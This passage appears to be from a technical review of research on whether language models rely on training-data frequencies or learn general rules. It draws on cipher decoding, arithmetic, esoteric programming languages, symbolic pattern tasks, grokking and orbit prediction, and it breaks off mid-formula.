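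Variance also weights every word equally. A 1,000-word solution to a physics problem might contain 990 words of ordinary phrasing and ten that are the results of calculations. A program that counted phrases might predict the 990 words about as well as a language model does and account for most of the variance, but it couldn't solve the problem.

The timing of the phases supports this distinction. In the last phase, the three measures lost the most explanatory power in the largest models, which were already outperforming smaller ones on standard tests. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that these models were using more complex cues. Some of the unexplained variance could also come from runs of more than five words, which they didn't count.

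### Matching the training text to the test

Word frequencies could still affect test scores, and Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, measured by how much. They compared the words in a test with the words in a training corpus (a large collection of text) using

−Σ *Q*(*w*) log₂ *P*(*w*),

where *Q*(*w*) is the share of the test's words that are the word *w*, and *P*(*w*) is the same share in the corpus. This is the cross-entropy between the two sets of word frequencies, so for a given test it is lowest when they match. The unit is the bit, because the logarithm is to base 2. A reduction of one bit means that the corpus uses the test's words twice as often, on a geometric average. Typical values in the study were around 11 bits, which corresponds to a word that makes up one in 2,048 words of the corpus.

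Kim and colleagues first trained models with 400 million, 1.33 billion or 3.36 billion weights from scratch on samples of four web corpora, using the same training method. They evaluated the models on ten tests, most of which give several possible answers and count the one the model assigns the highest probability as its choice. On each of the ten tests, corpora with a better word match produced higher scores. Two newer corpora, DCLM and FineWeb-Edu, have a reputation for quality, but the older corpus C4 had a better word match and produced higher scores on HellaSwag and PIQA, two tests of everyday common sense.

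This part of the study shows only a correlation, because the corpora also differ in subject matter and in how their makers selected the pages. For a controlled test, the researchers took one corpus at a time and ranked its documents by how much each improved or worsened the word match with seven chosen tests. They trained models with 1.34 billion weights on the highest-ranked 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of documents, or on all of them. Each model trained on 70 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

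With DCLM, accuracy on the seven tests rose each time the researchers kept a smaller share of documents. The gain was about 14 percentage points per bit of improvement in the match, compared with about 8 points per bit for FineWeb-Edu. Both rates are calculated from improvements much smaller than a bit. For FineWeb-Edu, keeping only the best 20% of documents lowered the cross-entropy from 11.32 to 10.93 bits and raised average accuracy from 59.1% to 61.9%.

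Accuracy on four other tests showed no consistent trend, which fits the same account because the selection had hardly changed the word match with those tests. For FineWeb-Edu, the match improved from 11.62 to 11.58 bits, which at 8 points per bit would raise accuracy by only 0.3 points. Scores varied by more than that between models trained from different starting weights.

Some of the gain might have come from test questions that were in the training text. When Kim and colleagues removed DCLM documents that shared a run of 13 words with a test, selected documents again and retrained, 3.4 points of a 4.1-point gain remained. The experiment shows that choosing documents by their words raises scores, but it does not isolate word frequency as the cause, because documents that use the vocabulary of a science test are also likely to contain the science being tested.

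The measure did not predict which corpus would give the best results on tests of grammar, arithmetic or languages other than English. Kim and colleagues point out that word counts contain no information about syntax or about which facts occur together. They tested mainly base models, so it is unclear how much of the effect remains after later training.

### Ciphers with probable and improbable answers

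A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, starting again at *a* after *z*. With a shift of 13, *cat* becomes *png*, and moving each letter back 13 places recovers *cat*. The procedure works the same way for every message, so someone who knows it should be able to apply it to unlikely messages as well as to likely ones.

GPT-4 was among the strongest language models in 2023, but its accuracy at decoding a simple cipher depended heavily on the message. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) started with 100 sentences from a news site. They made a second set by replacing some words with improbable ones of the same length, such as *bridge* with *jungle*, and a third by shuffling the words of the second. They then encoded all three sets by shifting each letter 13 places in the alphabet, and asked GPT-4 to decode them.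 It got 51% of the news sentences right but only 13% of the shuffled ones.

GPT-4's wrong answers were often fluent sentences. One sentence it was given to decode, with each letter shifted 12 places in the alphabet, was about something that nobody had exactly planned. GPT-4 decoded it as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

McCoy and colleagues explain the effect with Bayes' theorem:

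*P*(answer | message) ∝ *P*(message | answer) × *P*(answer).

For a cipher, the first factor on the right should be 1 for the correct answer and 0 for all others, which makes the second factor irrelevant. But if the model decodes unreliably, several answers remain possible and their ordinary probabilities matter. Suppose the evidence from the letters favours the correct word over a similar one by 20 to 1, but the similar word is 50 times as common in that position. The odds for the correct word are then 20 to 50, a probability of 29%. If both words were equally common, its probability would be 95%. McCoy and colleagues claim only that training on prediction should produce behaviour like this calculation, not that the network carries it out.

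How common a task is also affects how well a model does it. People in online forums hide puzzle answers and spoilers by shifting each letter 13 places in the alphabet, so this cipher is about 60 times as common on the web as a shift of 2. GPT-4 did much better with the shift of 13, as expected from training that weights each input by how often it occurs.

McCoy and colleagues found similar differences in other tasks. The table also includes a letter-counting result from *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025). Pig Latin is a word game in which *frogs* becomes *ogsfray*.

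| Task for GPT-4 | Cases compared | More common case | Less common case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift of 13 | Probable or improbable answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse a list of words | Probable or improbable answer | 97% | 53% |
| Count letters | Answer is 30 or 29 | 97% | 17% |
| Translate into Pig Latin | Common or rare version of the game | 42% | 23% |
| Encode with a shift of 13 | Probable or improbable input | 21% | 11% |

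GPT-4 could score 97% on lists of 30 letters without counting them well. A model that estimates the length as about thirty and outputs the most common number nearby will answer 30 for these lists, but it will also give that answer, incorrectly, for lists of 29.

### Rare, hard or awkward to read

A rare task may also be harder, which could explain the lower score. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) point out in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* that shift ciphers can separate difficulty from frequency, because a cipher's difficulty depends on the number of steps through the alphabet, while its frequency depends on which shifts people use. GPT-4 scores lower on a shift of 2 than on a shift of 13, even though a shift of 2 needs fewer steps, so the number of steps cannot explain the lower score.

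A shift of 13 has one advantage besides being common. Since the alphabet has 26 letters, moving 13 places forwards or backwards leads to the same letter, so a model that shifts in the wrong direction will still be right with 13 but wrong with 2 or 12. This weakens the comparison between shifts, but it cannot explain the difference between probable and improbable sentences, which all had the same shift.

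Another possible cause is that models process tokens rather than individual letters, which could make any task about letters difficult. To test this, McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to spell 1,000 single-token words, and it spelled 99.9% correctly. Their replacement words also had the same number of letters or tokens as the originals. Accuracy rose with the probability of the sentence across the three sets, even though the shuffled sentences contained the same words as the second set.

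These controls make frequency the best explanation for the cipher results, but GPT-4 may still have learned a rule. A person decoding by hand would also notice mistakes more easily in a sensible sentence than in a jumbled one. The results are more consistent with a model that applies the rule unreliably and fills the gaps with likely words.

*Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) describes a way to measure a model's preference for certain shifts directly. The method is to ask small models which shift produced a string of random letters. Every shift is equally plausible for such a string, so any consistent preference must come from the model.

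### Familiar numbers in arithmetic

Frequency and difficulty are harder to separate in arithmetic. *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (Razeghi, Logan and colleagues, 2022) counted how often the numbers in a problem occurred in the training text. For 23 × 18 = 414, the counts could include how often 23 appeared at all and how often it appeared near 18 or 414. Models were more accurate on problems whose numbers were more frequent, whereas a model that had fully learned multiplication would be equally accurate whatever their frequency.

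Numbers that are frequent in training text also tend to be easier to calculate with. According to the review *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026), small whole numbers, round numbers and common dates dominate the numbers in training text, while long numbers are rare. Multiplying long numbers also takes more steps, so models might be worse at it even if they were trained on a flawless dataset in which all numbers were equally frequent. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports that accuracy at arithmetic was between 97.7% and 99.6% with two-digit numbers and lower with four and six digits. Either the rarity of long numbers or the extra steps could explain this pattern.

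The same study also put a vertical bar between the digits of the numbers, and accuracy fell by between 11 and 30 percentage points in three versions of a model. The bars don't make the arithmetic harder, so difficulty cannot explain this drop. They make the input rarer but also change its tokens, and the test doesn't show which effect matters more.

How a model splits numbers into tokens affects its arithmetic. If a model receives 1234 as "123" and "4" but 567 as a single token, the units, tens and hundreds do not line up. *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Singh and Strouse, who found that accuracy depended on how a model split numbers and that different splits caused different systematic errors. Anyone comparing frequent with rare numbers therefore has to check that the model splits them in the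 same way.

Commercial models often avoid the problem by using tools for large calculations. They have also become better at arithmetic, though they still make mistakes (*Close enough?*, 2026). Training can help even without tools. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025), reinforcement learning raised models' accuracy at multiplication from about 0% to 100%, even when only a tenth of their earlier training examples had included the working.

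### Reasoning models on the same tests

If word frequencies affect a model's answers because the model is uncertain, they should have less effect when it can work through the problem first. Suppose that careful decoding in the Bayesian example favours the correct word by 1,000 to 1 instead of 20 to 1. The correct word then has a probability of 95%, even against a word 50 times as common.

In an example from *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025), GPT-4o decoded a message correctly, writing out how each letter changed, but encoded a message incorrectly when it gave the answer at once. Prabhakar and colleagues found that probability still affected models' answers when they wrote out steps. GPT-4o also still did better on natural text than on random text, with best exact-match scores of 36% and 20% for a shift of 12.

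Reinforcement learning trains reasoning models to work through problems step by step before they answer. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated several of their tests with o1-preview, an early OpenAI model of this kind. It decoded 92% of the most probable messages and 47% of the least probable ones. It was much more accurate than GPT-4, but the gap remained large. In all four tasks that varied the probability of the answer, o1-preview also tended to produce more reasoning tokens when the answer was improbable.

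For o1-preview, the effect of how common a task is had mostly disappeared. The model scored 100% when forming acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9% when using the second letters, a much rarer task. Scores this close to the maximum can hide a difference, so the researchers made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with *i*, the model was substantially better at sorting the list in alphabetical order than in reverse. With improbable cipher messages, it again did better with a shift of 13 than with a shift of 12.

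On acronyms and ciphers, o1-preview also used far more reasoning tokens for the rare version than for the common one, even when its accuracy was almost the same. On the other three pairs of tasks, it used about the same number for both versions.

McCoy and colleagues suggest two reasons why frequencies still affected a reasoning model. The model writes its intermediate steps by predicting text, so it may get an improbable step wrong. It may also favour a line of reasoning that leads to a more plausible answer. They could not check either explanation because OpenAI disclosed the length of the model's reasoning but not its content. They propose letting models run computer programs, which execute the same steps however unusual the input is.

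### Programming in rare languages

In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) gave five more recent models a comparable test in computer programming. The models had to solve 80 standard problems, such as adding two numbers or counting primes, in esoteric programming languages, which people mostly invent as jokes or puzzles. Brainfuck has only eight commands, Befunge-98 programs run in several directions across a grid, and Shakespeare programs are written as plays. In Whitespace, only spaces, tabs and line breaks have any meaning.

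These esoteric programming languages can express any computation that Python can, but far fewer people use them. On GitHub, a large website for sharing code, Sharma and Chopra counted 684,596 projects labelled as Python and at most 2,028 for each esoteric language. They used these counts as a stand-in for frequency in the training text, which the companies do not disclose.

The best models solved all 80 problems in Python and JavaScript. In the esoteric languages, no model solved more than 11.2%, and the problems they solved were all from the easiest quarter, even though the prompt included full documentation and some methods allowed up to five attempts with error messages in between. Adding three worked examples raised the average score by 0.8 percentage points.

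A few months later, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, gave models the same problems in four of the languages but let them work as agents. An agent could edit files, run its programs any number of times and reuse its own code from earlier problems. It could submit each solution to hidden tests up to three times. GPT-5.4 was tested in both studies, so the table compares its best score under any method in the first with its score as an agent in the second.

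| Language | GitHub projects | GPT-5.4, first study | GPT-5.4 as agent | Claude Opus 4.6 as agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 6.2% | 98.8% | 80.0% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 11.2% | 100% | 80.0% |
| Unlambda | 25 | 1.2% | not tested | not tested |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% | 100% | 87.5% |

The languages had not become more common between the two tests of GPT-5.4, so its low scores in the first study showed how little it could do in a few attempts, not that it couldn't program in languages it had rarely seen. Weaker agents gained much less. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 24.7% across the four languages, and Kimi K2.5 averaged 11.3%.

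The strongest agents often wrote a Python program to generate code in the rare languages Brainfuck and Befunge-98, then tested and corrected the Python. On one early problem, Opus 4.6 wrote 1,884 bytes of Brainfuck by hand and failed the hidden tests, then wrote a Python program that produced 24,500 bytes of Brainfuck and passed. In Python, it could name memory cells and reuse working parts, while writing Brainfuck by hand requires keeping track of every cell.

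When Sharma and colleagues prohibited such generators, Opus 4.6 solved 27 of the 80 Brainfuck problems instead of 64, and GPT-5.4 solved 29 instead of 79. Generators in JavaScript or Rust worked about as well as Python ones for GPT-5.4 and somewhat less well for Opus 4.6. The agents thus handled Brainfuck, a rare language, largely by turning the task into one in a common language. Sharma and colleagues report that prohibiting generators made little difference for Whitespace and Shakespeare.

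Weaker agents did not improve much when the researchers described this strategy to them in words, because they still had to build a generator that worked. With a small library of working helper code that contained no solutions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from solving 12 problems in Brainfuck to solving 64, and GPT-5.4 mini went from 5 to 53. Haiku 4.5 went only from 4 to 7.

The low scores in the first study may have had causes other than rarity. Sharma and Chopra checked whether tokenisation prevented the models from writing Whitespace, and found that the tokens could reproduce a working program exactly. The models had instead added visible characters, such as formatting marks and explanations, although the prompt told them not to. The later scores of 100% confirm that tokens were not a barrier.

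Difficulty is harder to rule out. The scores in Python show that the problems themselves were easy enough, and Sharma and Chopra point out that models can solve olympiad mathematics problems, which are harder than anything in their collection. But it is still uncertain how hard it is to express a solution in each language, and the evidence suggests that rarity is not the only cause of the low scores. Brainfuck has over 180 times as many GitHub projects as Shakespeare, yet both GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 scored lower on Brainfuck as agents.

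Sharma and Chopra acknowledge they have not proved that rarity causes the gap. To do that, they say, researchers would have to invent a small language, keep its difficulty constant and vary how many examples of it a model sees in training.

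## When a network stops relying on frequencies and learns a rule

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) ran an experiment along the lines of Sharma and Chopra's proposal, but with a much simpler task. They varied whether a network could solve the task using the frequencies of individual symbols or needed a rule that works for any symbols.

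### Completing a pattern in arbitrary symbols

The network receives three symbols in one of two patterns, ABA or ABB, followed by the first two symbols of another sequence, which it has to complete in the same pattern. For example, "fep zil" should continue with "fep" after "dax wug dax", and with "zil" after "dax wug wug". Each item uses four different symbols drawn at random, and the two patterns are equally common. In the standard version, any symbol can be an A or a B, so no single symbol indicates the pattern. The network has to compare the third symbol with the first two to find which one it matches.

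In the biased versions, some symbols always play the same role during training, half of them only as A and the other half only as B. If this applies to every symbol, the third symbol alone is enough to identify the pattern. Suppose "dax" and "fep" are always A, while "wug" and "zil" are always B. If the third symbol is "dax", the pattern is ABA and the answer is the fourth symbol. If it is "wug", the pattern is ABB and the answer is the fifth. A network that has learned these frequencies does not need to compare two symbols. For the test, Li and Webb reversed the roles.

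| Item | Complete sequence | Incomplete sequence | Correct answer | Answer from frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | dax wug dax | fep zil | fep | fep |
| Reversed test | wug dax wug | zil fep | zil | fep |

When every symbol has a fixed role, the reversed items have probability zero in training. Testing on them, like testing on the number 45 in the divisibility example, can therefore distinguish a network that learned a rule from one that learned the exact frequencies of the training source.

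With 100 symbols, networks passed the reversed test if no symbol had a fixed role and failed it if all of them did. With much larger vocabularies, they passed at every level of bias, even though they could have scored perfectly in training by using the frequencies alone. A likely reason is that each of 10,000 symbols occurs only a hundredth as often as each of 100, so a network takes longer to learn all the roles separately, while every example helps it learn the general comparison. The test does not rule out every shortcut, because a network that had sorted the symbols into two groups could pass by choosing whichever of the last two symbols is in the same group as the third.

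### Swapping the role inside the network

Li and Webb also intervened in the network's calculation. They used a transformer with 12 layers and about 86 million weights, in which each layer represents each position in the sequence as a list of numbers. They averaged the lists at the third symbol, once over 1,000 ABA items and once over 1,000 ABB items built from the same symbols, so the difference between the two averages reflected only the pattern.

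They then gave the network new ABA items. At the third symbol, they subtracted the ABA average and added the ABB average in every layer, without changing the symbols. For ABB items they did the reverse. The flip rate is the share of items for which the network then gives the other pattern's answer, such as "zil" instead of "fep" in the training item above. A high flip rate means that the network represents the pattern in much the same way whatever the symbols are, and its answer depends on this representation.

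| What varied | Less diverse data | Flip rate | More diverse data | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbols with a fixed role | All | Near 0% | None | 98% |
| Number of symbols | 100 | 5% | 500 | Nearly 100% |
| Number of rules, with 100 symbols | 2 | 5% | 10 | 95% |
| Number of training examples | 200 | Near 0% | 100,000 | 100% |

The networks trained on only 200 examples failed on ordinary new items. The other networks with low flip rates scored near the maximum on these items, so an ordinary test could not have distinguished them from the networks with high flip rates.

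Some of the comparisons in the table are harder to interpret than they look. The ten rules use patterns of five symbols, such as ABABA and ABCCC, so the sequences became longer as well as more varied. Li and Webb measured the flip rate of biased networks on reversed items. The fully biased networks already got these items wrong, so their flip rate is not independent of the reversed test. The 98% without fixed roles and the 5% with 100 symbols both seem to be for networks with two rules, 100 symbols and no bias. The paper doesn't explain the difference, though the two experiments used training sets of different sizes.

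A low flip rate also doesn't prove that a network has no rule. With 100 symbols and no fixed roles, a network can only succeed by comparing symbols. It might use a separate way of comparing for each symbol, and then adding an average over many symbols would not change its answer.

### Networks without attention

Attention seems well suited to this task because it lets a transformer compare each position with the earlier ones and copy information between them. In Li and Webb's transformers, three attention heads (the parallel units that carry out attention) linked the third symbol to the earlier symbol that matched it.

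To test whether attention was necessary, Li and Webb trained a plain network of about 17 million weights that had no attention and received all the symbols at once. With 10,000 symbols, its flip rate was 100% in all five runs. It also responded to bias as the transformer did. As more symbols had fixed roles, its accuracy on reversed items fell with 100 symbols but stayed perfect with 10,000. Three transformers that each lacked one feature of normal attention or weight sharing had flip rates between about 90% and 100%. The main difference was speed. The standard transformer reached its maximum accuracy after roughly 20,000 training steps, and the plain network after roughly 40,000.

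Li and Webb conclude that data diversity, rather than architecture, determines whether a network learns to represent the pattern abstractly. The evidence is good for this task, but the plain network still had some helpful inductive bias. It represented each symbol by the same list of numbers in every position and used the same lists to produce its answer, which makes copying easier. The sequences also had a fixed length, so the experiment did not test whether attention helps when the matching symbol could be anywhere in a long text. Architecture mattered more in image generators, where Kamb and Ganguli used a network's locality and its equal treatment of positions to predict which new pictures it would generate.

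The task also favoured learning a rule. When any symbol can play either role, a network that relies on fixed roles makes errors during training, and the loss penalises them. With real-world data, a shortcut may not cause such errors. For instance, a network may predict a planet's orbit accurately without learning the law of gravity.

### Learning to add long after memorising the answers

Networks can also learn a rule long after they have fitted all their training examples. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported and named this effect in *Grokking*. They trained small transformers on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap round as on a clock. With the numbers 0 to 112, for example, 100 + 20 gives 7, because 120 is 7 more than 113. On division with 97 numbers, the network fitted its training examples, half of all possible problems, in under 1,000 steps, but took nearly a million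 to solve the other half.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what such a network had learned. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition with 113 numbers, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no information about its size or neighbours. Each pair has only one correct answer, so the network could match the training frequencies perfectly either by storing a table of answers or by learning a method of addition.

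The network soon got the training pairs right, but its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low. After about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training set), that accuracy rose to almost 100%.

### The trigonometric method

The trained network places the numbers around a circle and adds them as angles. For a whole number *k*, it represents *a* by the cosine and sine of *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113, and does the same for *b*. It then combines them using the identity

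cos *w*(*a* + *b*) = cos *wa* cos *wb* − sin *wa* sin *wb*

and the matching identity for the sine. Finally, it gives each possible answer *c* a score proportional to cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*). This is highest when *a* + *b* and *c* differ by a multiple of 113, which is the definition of a correct answer.

One value of *k* would be enough in exact arithmetic, but some wrong answers would score almost as high as the right one. The network Nanda and colleagues examined used five. The table shows the cosines for 100 + 20, with 7 as the correct answer and 15 as a wrong one.

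| *k* | Score for 7 | Score for 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 35 | 1.00 | −0.99 |
| 41 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| 42 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 52 | 1.00 | −0.42 |
| Total | 5.00 | 1.40 |

With *k* = 14 alone, the two answers differ only in the third decimal place, but the correct answer is far ahead when all five are added at equal strength.

Several tests confirmed that the network worked this way. A weighted sum of the five cosines explained 95% of the variance in its scores. The loss rose significantly when the researchers removed any one of the five from the scores, but fell by 70% when they removed everything except the five.

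Once Nanda and colleagues knew the method, they could follow how it developed during training. For the first 1,400 epochs, the network memorised the training pairs, and its answers did not depend on the five values of *k*. From then until epoch 9,400, its answers to the training pairs depended increasingly on those values, though accuracy on new pairs was still low. In the last phase, up to epoch 14,000, the memorised part faded and the network began to solve new pairs. The method had therefore been developing gradually for a long time before test accuracy suddenly rose.

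Nanda and colleagues attribute the change to weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every training step. Weight decay favours the trigonometric method because it gives the right answers with smaller weights than the memorised table needs. Their networks did not generalise without weight decay or some other form of regularisation. However, Power and colleagues trained a network without weight decay that generalised after nearly a million steps, so weight decay is not always necessary.

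Late generalisation does not always happen, and it is not limited to addition or transformers. Power and colleagues' networks never generalised on some of the more complicated formulas within the training time, even when they had seen 95% of the table. In *Too Big to Think* (2025), a transformer with about 10 million weights trained for 1.5 million steps on ordinary sums and still got none of the held-out problems combining 5 and 7 right. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, produced late generalisation with images, text and molecules, and Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it even in linear regression. According to *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026), an image generator trained on pictures of numbers also learned modular addition late, using the same trigonometric identities.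 But *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier work in which different training settings produced different mechanisms for the same task.

### A change that ordinary tests miss

Li and Webb saw a similar delay in their networks with 50 and 100 symbols. These soon reached 95% accuracy on new items with a flip rate of 5% or less, but the flip rate rose sharply much later in training. With 50 symbols, the rise took about 6.5 times as many steps as reaching high accuracy. In modular addition, test accuracy jumps when the late change occurs, but here it was already high, so the change in how the networks solved the task was visible only through the intervention. Li and Webb call the earlier solution statistical but do not describe how it works.

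A much smaller transformer, with two layers and about half a million weights, skipped the earlier stage. Its flip rate was already 96% when it first reached high accuracy on the 50-symbol task. Li and Webb suggest that it lacked the capacity for the statistical solution.

*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026) gives a different explanation for a similar result in modular division. In its experiments, small networks generalised as soon as they fitted the training data, while larger ones memorised first. Some of the small networks had more than enough capacity to memorise the whole training set, so a lack of capacity could not be the reason. Song and Ye propose that the outcome depends on whether a network memorises or generalises faster. They measured how long networks of each size took to fit random labels with the same information content, and how long they took to generalise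 on the real task. Larger networks memorised much faster but generalised only somewhat faster. The size at which memorising became faster than generalising was correlated with the size at which delayed generalisation first appeared, though the two did not match exactly.

Speed may also explain the behaviour of Li and Webb's small network, since facts about 50 symbols should take up little of its half a million weights. Nobody has tested this explanation on the ABA task.

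### The same task in a large language model

*Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) points out that most large language models see each text about once, so the sequence of memorising first and generalising later does not carry over to them in a simple way from networks trained for thousands of epochs on one small table of examples.

Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, looked for a comparable delay in models with 35 to 130 million weights trained on web text. They used pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, and counted a model as correct if it gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability. They then split the pairs by whether their key phrase occurred word for word in the training text. For five of the six kinds of grammar that met their selection criteria, accuracy reached 80% sooner on the pairs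 whose key phrase had occurred there. Random divisions of the same pairs rarely produced such a long delay. However, the phrases that occurred may also contain more common words, so word frequency could explain part of the delay.

There is more direct evidence that a large model can represent a pattern abstractly. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave Llama3-70B, an openly available model with 70 billion weights, two complete ABA or ABB sequences of random words or word pieces and asked it to finish a third. It was right 95% of the time. They found three groups of attention heads that work one after another:

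1. Heads in the early layers mark each symbol's role, A or B, by comparing it with the other symbols in its sequence.
2. Heads in the middle layers predict which role comes next.
3. Heads in the later layers find the symbol that has this role in the unfinished sequence and output it.

Yang and colleagues tested this account by copying activity from one prompt into another in which the same symbol had a different role. The copied activity shifted the model's answer as predicted. When they switched off the most important heads in any of the three groups, the probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero. Switching off other heads in the same layers had no such effect until almost all of them were off.

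The abstraction was only approximate, because activity in the first two groups still contained some information about the particular symbols. Li and Webb's small networks developed only the first of the three groups, and used another method to apply the pattern to the unfinished sequence. Their findings about diverse data therefore cover only part of what happens in Llama3-70B, whose mixed training text is much harder to vary in a controlled way.

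### Arithmetic from many partial patterns

For ordinary arithmetic, language models seem to use a less tidy method than the addition network's five cosines. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, examined Llama3-8B, a smaller model of the same family, as it answered problems such as 226 − 68 in a single step. They found that about 200 neurons (individual units) in each of the later layers did most of the calculation, and that 91% of these responded to a recognisable pattern in the numbers. When the result of a subtraction lay between 150 and 180, one neuron became active and raised the scores of all the numbers in that range. Others responded to an even first number, to a particular remainder or to certain digits.

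Several patterns together can give the answer, though no single one does. The range from 150 to 180 contains 31 numbers. If other neurons boost numbers that end in 8, only 158, 168 and 178 remain, and further patterns can separate those. When Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons for one kind of pattern, accuracy on problems that fit it fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. They call the mechanism a "bag of heuristics" and conclude that the model neither stores all the answers nor follows one algorithm.

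They also examined checkpoints of another model, Pythia-6.9B. The patterns accumulated gradually and already explained most of the model's arithmetic at the earliest checkpoint that could calculate well. They found no sign that the patterns had replaced a different method, or that the model switched to an algorithm late in training, as happens in modular addition.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), a later study of a closely related model, found a more orderly process. The researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model first computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February, although it represents the months in a circle and so might have been expected to add them with a cycle of 12, as Nanda and colleagues' network would. When the researchers copied the relevant activity from a month question into an ordinary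 addition problem, the model answered with the sum from the month question, sometimes plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and never with a month. Even when the model had named the wrong month, this procedure recovered the correct sum 63% of the time, so many of its errors came from the conversion.

In one layer, 28 neurons do most of this addition, whether the sum involves months, weekdays, hours or plain numbers. Switching them off reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%. The neurons form groups whose activity repeats every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 numbers, and each group computes the sum's position in its own cycle. Two of them register whether the sum is odd or even, and without them the model more often answered with a neighbouring number.

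The two accounts of arithmetic are easier to reconcile than their conclusions suggest. Nikankin and colleagues treat a neuron that responds to every fifth number as a heuristic, while Feucht and colleagues treat it as part of an addition mechanism. The modular addition network also consists of partial patterns, since the cosine for *k* = 14 has nearly the same value at 7 and 15. It amounts to a rule because together its patterns cover practically every pair. Llama3-8B's patterns leave gaps, and on the problems it got wrong, its neurons tended to give the correct answer too little support, although many of them matched the problem.

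The patterns apply to more than one way of writing a problem. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) found that three Llama models used a common core of neurons for arithmetic written in symbols, as word problems and as computer code. When a model solved a problem in one form but not in another, copying these neurons' activity from the successful attempt into the failed one corrected over 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction. The wording of a question can still affect whether models answer correctly. *At the Edge of Understanding* (Suresh, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) found that typos in one word out of 20 lowered GPT-5-thinking-nano's accuracy on a broad knowledge test from 91% to 86%.

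Nearly all this evidence about arithmetic comes from Llama models that read each number as a single token and add or subtract small whole numbers without writing out any steps. Nikankin and colleagues note that models reading numbers digit by digit might work differently, because the methods people learn at school depend on separating the digits.

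## Predicting planetary orbits with and without the law of gravity

To add correctly on a clock, a network has to do something equivalent to addition. But it can predict a planet's next position either by extending a curve fitted to the planet's past positions or by calculating the pull of gravity. If both methods give the same positions, they have the same loss, so training on prediction doesn't favour either.

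### Kepler's ellipses and Newton's force

In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves along an ellipse with the sun at one focus, and that the square of its period *T* is proportional to the cube of the size of its orbit. Astronomers could predict the planets very well from such patterns, but the patterns did not explain the orbits or apply to other problems. Isaac Newton's law of gravitation does both. Two bodies with masses *m*₁ and *m*₂ at a distance *r* attract each other with the force

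*F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂/*r*²,

where *G* is a constant.

A planet in a circular orbit of radius *r* and period *T* moves at speed 2π*r*/*T*. Its acceleration towards the sun is the speed squared divided by *r*, or 4π²*r*/*T*². Kepler's pattern makes *T*² proportional to *r*³, so the acceleration is proportional to 1/*r*². Newton attributed this acceleration to a force that acts between any two masses, so his law also covers tides and falling stones.

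### A network trained on simulated solar systems

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network that predicts orbits also takes this step. They used Newton's laws to simulate 10 million solar systems, each with one to ten planets and a star with between half and five times the sun's mass. They recorded the planets' positions at intervals of a week or six months and divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, so that a transformer could predict the next position the way a language model predicts the next word.

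The transformer, which had 109 million weights, accurately predicted orbits in solar systems it had not been trained on, with an *R*² above 0.9999. One step ahead, its mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a baseline that always repeats the planet's last known position. A hundred steps ahead, it was still about 1,000 times smaller.

### The inductive bias probe

Accurate predictions could come from either method, so Vafa and colleagues tested how the network generalises from very little data. In Newtonian mechanics, the future of a planet and its star depends only on their state, which consists of the two masses, the relative position and the relative velocity (six numbers in a plane). A network that relies on the state should make similar predictions for orbits with similar states, whatever new quantity it learns to predict.

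The researchers made 100 small datasets of 100 examples each. In each dataset, the output was a different weighted sum of the six numbers. They trained a separate copy of the network on each dataset, a procedure called fine-tuning, and then recorded the copies' answers for other inputs. For two inputs *x* and *x*′, the probe calculates

*I*(*x*, *x*′) = −average over datasets *D* of (*m*_D(*x*) − *m*_D(*x*′))²,

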